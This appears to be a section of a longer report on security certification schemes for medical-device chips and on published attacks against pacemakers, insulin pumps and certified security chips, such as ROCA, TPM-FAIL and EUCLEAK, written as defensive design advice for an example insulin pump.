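A full Common Criteria evaluation can take many months, which is hard to justify for an inexpensive processor. SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, adapts Common Criteria for connected devices. It has a shorter catalogue of requirements, and a device maker can reuse a certified chip's evidence when certifying a larger product. Vendors are also expected to handle reported flaws and provide secure updates, which suits a pump better than a certificate that discourages patches.

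PSA Certified, which Arm and several test laboratories launched in 2019, focuses on the root of trust inside a chip. At Level 1, the vendor answers a questionnaire and a laboratory checks the answers. At Level 2, the laboratory spends a limited time attacking the chip, mainly through software. Level 3 adds physical attacks.

| Scheme | What it covers | Levels | Side channels and fault injection |
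|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module, against a fixed list | 1 to 4 | No official side-channel test; protection against faults at Level 4 |
| Common Criteria | Whatever the security target defines | EAL1 to EAL7, plus a grade for resisting attack | Tested thoroughly in chips with the highest attack grade |
| SESIP | A chip or platform and its basic software | 1 to 5 | Tested if the vendor claims resistance to physical attackers |
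| PSA Certified | The root of trust in a chip | 1 to 3 for ordinary processors | Tested from Level 3 |

For the example pump, different schemes could cover different parts. The secure element should have a Common Criteria certificate with the highest attack grade, plus FIPS 140-3 if the maker wants federal customers. SESIP or PSA Certified would be enough for the main processor, because the design already assumes an attacker may take it over. The motor controller needs more care because it enforces the limits, so PSA Certified Level 3 or its SESIP equivalent would be a reasonable minimum.

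FDA's guidance doesn't mention any of these three schemes. A certificate can support a maker's argument, but it doesn't replace the threat model or the tests on the finished device.

### Standards written for medical devices

IEC 60601-4-5, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2021, is more explicit about hardware than FDA is. It applies an industrial security standard, IEC 62443-4-2, to medical electrical equipment. The industrial standard has four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse to protection against well-funded specialists. For embedded devices, it asks for these features:

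- a check on the integrity of start-up code, from level 1
- a start-up check based on the supplier's root of trust, protection for that root, and resistance to physical tampering, from level 2
- hardware protection for the keys that identify users and devices, from level 3

An insulin pump designed for level 3 would therefore need something like a secure element or a well-protected security block. But IEC 60601-4-5 is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than requirements. FDA's guidance cites a companion standard, IEC 62443-4-1, which covers how a company develops products rather than which protections they contain.

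IEEE 2621 is a family of standards for connected diabetes devices, including glucose monitors and insulin pumps. It grew out of a 2016 Diabetes Technology Society programme, and its method comes from Common Criteria. A protection profile sets shared requirements, and a laboratory tests the device against them. The requirements cover functions such as protected communication, verified updates and integrity checks, so a maker can choose the chip that provides them.

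IEEE 2621 probably fits the example pump best, because the laboratory evaluates the whole medical device rather than one component. Testing the finished pump might reveal that the maker left the secure element's default channel keys in place, which a chip certificate can't show. The standard is voluntary, though, and covers security rather than dosing, so a pump could pass with an hourly limit too high for a child.

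### What hospitals ask for

The federal rule on validated cryptography covers veterans' and military hospitals. State, county and city hospitals aren't federal agencies, so they need a FIPS-validated module only if their own rules, their state or a contract requires one. Before bidding, a pump maker should check whether the tender requires a "validated" module or just a "compliant" one, because a vendor can call a product compliant without sending it to a laboratory.

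Other hospitals still have a reason to ask for FIPS-validated encryption. US health privacy rules require them to notify patients after a breach of unsecured health information. Federal guidance treats properly encrypted information as secured, and defines proper encryption by reference to NIST publications and FIPS-validated processes. If someone stole a pump that stored glucose records, the hospital might not have to notify the patient, as long as the records were properly encrypted and the thief didn't also get the key.

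The standard disclosure form for medical device security, MDS2, probably influences most purchases more than a certificate does. The manufacturer uses it to describe the device's security features. FDA says the form can supply some of the information it recommends for labelling, which also includes a list of network ports, a software bill of materials and the date when support ends. Because these answers come from the manufacturer, a hospital buying pumps that set their own doses should also ask for the penetration test report.

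### Binding rules, advice and what nobody tests

| Status | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| Binding on the pump maker | Section 524B and FDA's quality regulation in the US; the Medical Device Regulation in Europe, and the AI Act once its duties apply |
| Binding on others | The Cyber Resilience Act for the chip vendor; FIPS 140-3 for federal buyers |
| Advisory | FDA's guidance documents; IEC 60601-4-5 |
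| Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Common Criteria, SESIP, PSA Certified and IEEE 2621 |

No binding rule requires the pump maker to use a secure element, remote attestation or a separate processor for dose limits. This is defensible, because a rule that named a particular chip in 2022 might now require outdated cryptography. But the rules can allow both a pump with an independent motor controller and one that loses all its dose limits as soon as malware reaches the main processor.

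Chip laboratories test whether keys stay secret, and FDA reviews whether the pump's approved model gives safe doses. No scheme here has a standard test of how much insulin a patient would receive if an attacker controlled the processor running that model. FDA recommends that makers analyze attacks on many patients, and that analysis could include such a test, but the maker decides how to design it.

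The test would be simple. An engineer could load hostile software on the main processor, request the largest dose at every step, then request none, and measure what comes out of the needle. The engineer could repeat this with the secure element erased, the radio jammed, and the battery removed and replaced. The example pump should never release more than 3 units in any hour of automatic delivery. A clinician would still have to judge whether that amount, or a long period with none, was safe for the patient.

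## Have certified chips and real medical devices withstood attack?

Independent researchers have done some of the testing that no regulator requires. They took control of several medical devices without breaking any cryptography, because none protected the functions they attacked. Certified security chips have resisted attack better, but researchers have extracted keys from those too, once through a flaw that about 80 evaluations had missed. None of the cases below involved an attacker harming a patient.

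### The 2008 defibrillator study

Halperin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, took control of an implant that went on sale in the US in 2003. Shapiro (2008), in *Pacemakers Are Vulnerable to Hackers*, identifies it as Medtronic's Maximo DR, a combined pacemaker and defibrillator. The researchers worked out part of its radio protocol with an oscilloscope and a software radio, a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer. According to slides by Denning and colleagues, they could then read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off treatment, and induce fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that is soon fatal without a shock.

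An interviewee in the BBC's *Could hackers break my heart via my pacemaker?* estimated that the attack took a team two days and about $30,000, and worked only within 20 centimetres. Kevin Fu, who led the research, told the BBC that the model was no longer on sale and that the risks had been addressed. In *Hacking Medical Devices*, Schneier quotes the researchers telling patients that the risk was low and that nobody should refuse a recommended implant because of the study.

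The defibrillator ran genuine firmware throughout, so secure boot would have made no difference. It lacked a way to check who was sending the commands. If it had sent a fresh nonce and required a signature from an approved programmer, the attack would have failed. Fixed limits on treatment would have helped less than they do in an insulin pump, because inducing fibrillation was a legitimate function that doctors used to test whether the defibrillator could stop it.

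Checking a signature at each clinic visit would hardly affect an implant's battery, although energy use is the usual objection to cryptography in implants. Elektroniknet's *Biotronik*, an interview with a pacemaker maker's head of chip development, stresses that the chip has to work for years on a tiny energy budget. One signature in NXP's SE050 uses about as much energy as 130 pacing pulses, or roughly two minutes of continuous pacing, so the effect would be small even if checking a signature takes twice as much energy as making one. A stream of false requests could drain the battery, though, and Halperin and colleagues proposed defences that draw no power from it.

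Medtronic insulin pumps also accepted radio commands without properly checking the sender, and the attack worked at a much longer range. In 2011, the security researcher Barnaby Jack demonstrated control of the pumps from up to 300 feet (about 90 metres) away. A separate motor controller with its own dose limits would have reduced the danger even without a proper sender check.

### Ten years of research on Biotronik pacemakers

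Marie Moe, a security researcher whose life depends on a pacemaker, began studying products made by the German company Biotronik in 2015. In *Embodied Vulnerabilities* (2017), she lists reasons implants are hard to secure, including old technology, long service lives, and a lack of software updates and security testing.

The early work examined the equipment around the implant. *Security testing of the pacemaker ecosystem* (2020), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a hard-coded key shared by all programmers of one type. It also reports no mutual authentication in the home monitor, the bedside unit that forwards data from the implant, so the two ends of a connection did not both have to prove their identity. *Experimental Security Analysis of Connected Pacemakers* (Bour, Moe and Borgaonkar, 2022) examines the same link between monitor and server without access to the maker's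 designs.

In mnemonic's *Uncovering vulnerabilities in pacemakers*, Moe criticized recoverable keys and the use of DES, a cipher that researchers broke in the 1990s by trying every key. But the team found no way to send commands to an implant remotely, and Moe concluded that the implant was "not at immediate risk from hackers".

Other makers' programmers were no more secure. xs sniper, a security researcher's blog, reported that seven pacemaker programmers from four manufacturers did not authenticate themselves to the implants. Four of the programmers contained more than 8,000 known vulnerabilities in third-party software libraries. Fixing those required ordinary software updates, not better key storage.

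In 2026, Moe, Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen presented an analysis of a pacemaker itself in a talk called *Hacking Hearts by Reverse Engineering Pacemaker Firmware*. Laskov (2026) reports in *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* that the team studied the Evia DR-T pacemaker and the ICS 3000 programmer. The pacemaker required no authentication or authorisation to change its settings or update its firmware, and the team demonstrated attacks from close range.

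Alinejad and Karlsen did the work for a master's thesis at the Norwegian university NTNU. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Hacket pacemaker*, reports that they ran code of their choice on a pacemaker once implanted in Moe. This shows that a removed implant can be useful to an attacker long after the patient has a new one. It doesn't contradict Moe's earlier conclusion, which was about remote attacks.

The pacemaker needed both a signature check in the boot ROM, which would have stopped the foreign code, and authenticated commands, which would have protected the settings. The signature check alone would not have kept anyone close enough from sending a dangerous setting, and an attacker who opened a removed implant could still have installed other firmware if only the commands were authenticated.

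BIOTRONIK says it distributed ICS 3000 programmers between 2001 and 2012, so the results are weak evidence about pacemakers on sale today, but better evidence about the implants patients still have, since an implant may stay in use for a decade.

### Faulty code that the manufacturer had approved

*Hacking for Fun and Glucose* (2022) describes an insulin pump that behaved incorrectly because of logic errors in its software, which signed firmware would not have prevented. After seeing this, the researchers copied the firmware from a Tandem t:slim X2 pump by hand and analysed it for similar flaws. The t:slim X2 can run Control-IQ, one of the automatic dosing algorithms described earlier, so a logic error could be serious.

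| Device | What was missing | What would have stopped the attack | What would have made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic defibrillator, 2008 | Authentication of radio commands | A signed reply to a fresh nonce | Secure boot; a tamper mesh |
| Medtronic insulin pumps, 2011 | The same | The same | The same |
| Biotronik pacemaker, 2026 | Authentication of settings and firmware | Authenticated commands, plus a signature check in the boot ROM | A secure element that only stored keys |
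| Tandem insulin pump, 2022 | Effective protection against copying the firmware | Encrypted memory, with the key in protected hardware | Secure boot, because the faulty code was genuine |

Encrypted memory would have stopped the researchers from copying the Tandem pump's firmware, but the logic errors would have remained, and fewer people could have found them. A manufacturer that encrypts its firmware should therefore give outside testers another way to examine it.

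### ROCA: weak keys from a certified generator

An RSA public key is the product of two secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out which two. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon, a German chipmaker, used a shortcut. The shortcut produced only primes with a particular structure, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to check.

On its *ROCA* page, the Czech research group CRoCS says the flaw it found had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria EAL5+. The group published the flaw in 2017. It estimated the computing cost of breaking a key at $40 to $80 for 1,024 bits and $20,000 to $40,000 for 2,048 bits.

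RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) points out that the attacker needs only a public key and some computing time, and so doesn't have to touch the chip. Tamper sensors, hard coatings and a rule that the private key never leaves the chip don't prevent this attack.

In *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), CERT-EU told European institutions to replace vulnerable keys and devices. Large companies also released software updates. Estonia, whose identity cards used the affected chips, moved many of the cards to elliptic-curve keys, a change of algorithm that avoided replacing the hardware.

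### TPM-FAIL: keys from timing alone

In 2019, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues showed in *TPM-FAIL* that two widely used TPMs, an STMicroelectronics chip and a TPM that Intel implements in firmware, were vulnerable to timing attacks, a long-known type of attack. The time each TPM took to produce an elliptic-curve signature depended slightly on the secret random number k, so an attacker with enough measurements could recover the private key.

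Recovering a key took about 1,300 measurements and less than two minutes on the Intel version, and fewer than 40,000 measurements on the STMicroelectronics chip. The researchers also recovered a key over a local network by timing 45,000 connections to a server that signed with its TPM.

The affected products included devices validated to FIPS 140-2 Level 2 and Common Criteria EAL4+, under a protection profile that explicitly covered timing attacks. Security Boulevard's *TPM-FAIL* (2019) dates public knowledge of such attacks to at least 1993. Both companies released fixes.

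This attack is a good reason for the rate limit proposed for the example pump's secure element. If that element leaked as badly as the STMicroelectronics chip and took 77 milliseconds per signature, malware on the main processor could collect 40,000 measurements in about 51 minutes, without anyone opening the pump. A limit of 20 signatures an hour would increase that time to 83 days.

### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

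To make an ECDSA signature, a chip has to divide by k, which in arithmetic that wraps around means finding a number called k's inverse. Infineon's library found it with Euclid's algorithm, which takes more divisions for some inputs than for others. If the arithmetic wraps around at 97, for example, finding the inverse of 2 takes two divisions, while finding that of 60 takes eight.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the chip's electromagnetic emissions reveal enough about those divisions to recover the private key. To guard against this kind of attack, Infineon had disguised k by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too short. Infineon's fix is to make the random number as long as the numbers the curve uses.

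Roche demonstrated the attack on a smart card and on a YubiKey, a small device for signing in to websites. The attack took a few minutes of access to the opened YubiKey and about 24 hours of computing. Roche expects that more engineering would reduce the computing time to less than one hour. The equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used a €30,000 oscilloscope but thinks a cheaper one would have been enough.

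The flaw affects Infineon security chips that run the company's own cryptographic library, including its TPMs. Roche found the same leak in the OPTIGA Trust M, one of the five chips in the earlier energy comparison, but did not carry out the full key extraction on it. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) lists the company's iShield Key 1 as also affected. STMicroelectronics says its chips with certified side-channel resistance are not affected, because they calculate the inverse with a different method that runs in constant time.

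Roche counts about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of these chips between 2010 and 2024, all at one of the two highest grades for resisting attack. Other certified chips have failed too. In 2021, Roche's company NinjaLab reported extracting a cryptographic key from an older NXP secure element in Google's Titan security key with about 10 hours of access.

### Server TEEs in 2025

Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks published in autumn 2025, defeated the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Intel and AMD server processors. All three require physical access to the server's memory modules. The special hardware for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two cost less than $1,000.

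WireTap and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys, which let an attacker produce valid evidence that software is running in a protected environment when it isn't. TEE.fail worked on fully updated machines that Intel's attestation system rated trustworthy.

The weakness came from designing the processors to protect large memories at full speed. The same data written to the same memory address always encrypt to the same result, and the processors don't fully check whether old data have replaced new. Intel and AMD both replied that they don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind.

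A small microcontroller with all its memory on the same chip has no separate memory modules to attack, so these results have little bearing on a TrustZone-M processor in a pump. They matter more if the manufacturer runs its attestation verifier or a large dosing model in a rented data centre.

| Attack | Certification or assurance | Time unnoticed | Access | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria EAL5+ | At least 5 years | Public key only | New keys, made another way; some new devices |
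| TPM-FAIL | FIPS 140-2 Level 2; Common Criteria EAL4+ | Not established | Software on the machine, or a network connection | Firmware updates |
| EUCLEAK | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations at high attack grades | 14 years | A few minutes with the opened device | New library, which most existing chips can't install |
| Server TEEs | The makers' own attestation; physical attacks excluded | A known design limit | The server's memory modules | No full fix for existing processors |

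### A workbench or a radio

An attacker using EUCLEAK has to take the patient's pump, open it, measure it with laboratory equipment, and return it before the patient notices. In the YubiKey tests, opening the plastic case took minutes at most, and one opened device was confirmed to still work, but an attacker would also have to repackage it. In the example pump, a case switch wired to the secure element could erase the keys when the attacker opens the case.

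An attacker with a radio can skip all of this. Jack's range of 300 feet covers most of a hospital ward, and the same equipment can be reused on other patients. The worst insulin pumps can be attacked from across a room, but published attacks on implants such as the defibrillator and the pacemaker have needed a much shorter range. A range of 20 centimetres is still enough for someone sitting beside a patient on a bus, and the attack leaves no visible sign on the device.

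Discovery takes a lot of effort in both cases. Roche's project ran for two years, with long pauses, and began on a smart card that accepted test keys. Once Roche had published the method, repeating it took much less effort. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) says that the security company NCC Group received a request to duplicate EUCLEAK within months.

### What one extracted key is worth

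If every pump has its own key, EUCLEAK exposes only one pump at a time. The server can limit the damage further by checking the counter in the signed records. If the real pump has reached record 10,482 and the attacker's copy sends another record with that number, the server can detect that two devices are using the same key. Roche recommends the same check for sign-in devices.

The same few minutes of work give an attacker far more when devices share a key. In the programmers SINTEF examined, for example, extracting the hard-coded key from one exposed it for every programmer of that type.

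A manufacturer's own keys matter most. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), the public database entry for EUCLEAK, also lists the YubiHSM 2, a small module that companies use to protect keys on servers. If a pump maker used one to hold the key that signs software for a million pumps, an employee with brief access could extract it. By the ROCA figures, breaking a separate 2,048-bit key for each of those pumps would cost at least $20 billion, while breaking the one key that signs their software would cost as little as $20,000.

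Each server processor has its own attestation key, but a relying party often accepts evidence from any genuine processor. One stolen key can therefore support false evidence about many services until the chipmaker revokes it. A hospital that ties each pump's key to one patient limits the harm from a stolen key.

### Repair in a pump

Roche says that in the vast majority of cases, nobody can update the cryptographic library in a security chip already in use. YubiKeys sold with the flawed firmware will keep it, but Yubico has shipped new ones with its own library since May 2024.

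A pump maker with such a chip still has several options:

- Switch to another algorithm that the chip supports, through a signed update to the main processor and the server. Roche suggests avoiding ECDSA where a product allows it.
- Have the server reject repeated counter values and revoke the certificate of any pump that a patient reports lost.
- Replace the pumps gradually, starting with those whose keys give access to something valuable.

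Removing the secure element from the design would be a mistake, because a key in ordinary memory is easier to steal than one that requires a laboratory to extract. NinjaLab likewise advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys, since signing in with one is still safer than signing in without one.

The ability to change algorithms is worth paying for. A device that supported both RSA and elliptic curves could avoid ROCA by switching to elliptic curves, and EUCLEAK by switching to RSA for signatures, but a device that supported only one of them could not switch.

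If the flaw allows an attack by radio, the maker has to act faster. In 2019, eight years after Jack's demonstration, Medtronic recalled older MiniMed pumps because it couldn't adequately update them, and offered patients newer models. The FDA said about 4,000 US patients might be using the affected pumps. Some patients wanted to keep theirs because do-it-yourself dosing systems such as Loop used the same open radio link to control the pump.

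### Repair in an implant

A flaw like EUCLEAK is less urgent in an implant, because the attacker can't open the case while it is inside a patient. Whether the chip's electromagnetic signal can be measured from farther away is still an open research question. It is sensible to wait until the next planned operation to replace the implant. Williams (2026) notes in *The Pacemaker Patch* that replacing a pacemaker's battery requires surgery, sometimes as often as every five years. After the implant is replaced, the hospital should revoke its certificate and keep it away from anyone who could extract its keys.

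Missing authentication can't wait as easily, but a repair has risks of its own. In 2017, FDA approved a firmware update for about 465,000 US pacemakers from Abbott to reduce the risk of unauthorised commands. Patients had to visit a clinic, where the update took about three minutes. From experience with earlier updates, FDA gave these failure rates:

| Possible result | Rate | Expected number if all 465,000 patients had the update |
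|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

Fourteen failed pacemakers is a serious harm to accept to prevent an attack that nobody had reported on a patient. FDA left the decision to patients and their doctors, and did not recommend removing the pacemakers as a precaution. That seems right, since the best choice depends on how much a patient relies on pacing and whether anyone might want to target them.

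Equipment outside the body is easier to fix, but a fix can still take months. Medtronic (2025) disclosed flaws in two models of its MyCareLink bedside monitor on 24 July 2025 and announced the final security updates on 7 May 2026, more than nine months later.

### Missing protection or false confidence?

The medical cases mostly suggest that the greatest danger comes from missing basic protection. In the 2008 and 2011 attacks, the device accepted commands from a stranger. The Biotronik pacemaker accepted firmware as well. Even a secure element with the EUCLEAK flaw would have helped if each genuine programmer had used one to sign its commands. The attacker would first have had to obtain a programmer, open it and measure it, and the manufacturer could have revoked that programmer's certificate afterwards.

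The chip cases support a narrower complaint that buyers read too much into certificates. TPM-FAIL is especially awkward for the laboratories because the protection profile named the kind of attack that succeeded. EUCLEAK also weakens the earlier advice to rely on a high Common Criteria attack grade as evidence of side-channel resistance. That grade is still better evidence than a FIPS certificate, but it can't rule out a flaw that every evaluator missed.

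Many of the 80 evaluations covered successive versions of the same chips and the same library, under one German authority, the BSI, so they were far from 80 independent chances to find the flaw. An evaluator who sees that a function passed last time has less reason to examine it from scratch.

These cases can't show how often certified chips fail. Researchers publish the flaws they find in products on sale, but flaws that laboratories find before certification usually stay private. Researchers also study uncertified chips less, so a short list of published attacks doesn't mean those chips are safer.

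Common Criteria can also delay fixes, as critics say FIPS 140-3 does. Infineon had a corrected library by July 2024, but as far as Roche knew when publishing in September, it hadn't yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

A pump maker with a limited budget should therefore pay first for authenticated commands, signed firmware, separate keys and an independent dose limit. When choosing a secure element, it should ask the vendor whether a field update can replace the cryptographic library itself, not only the small programs that run on it.
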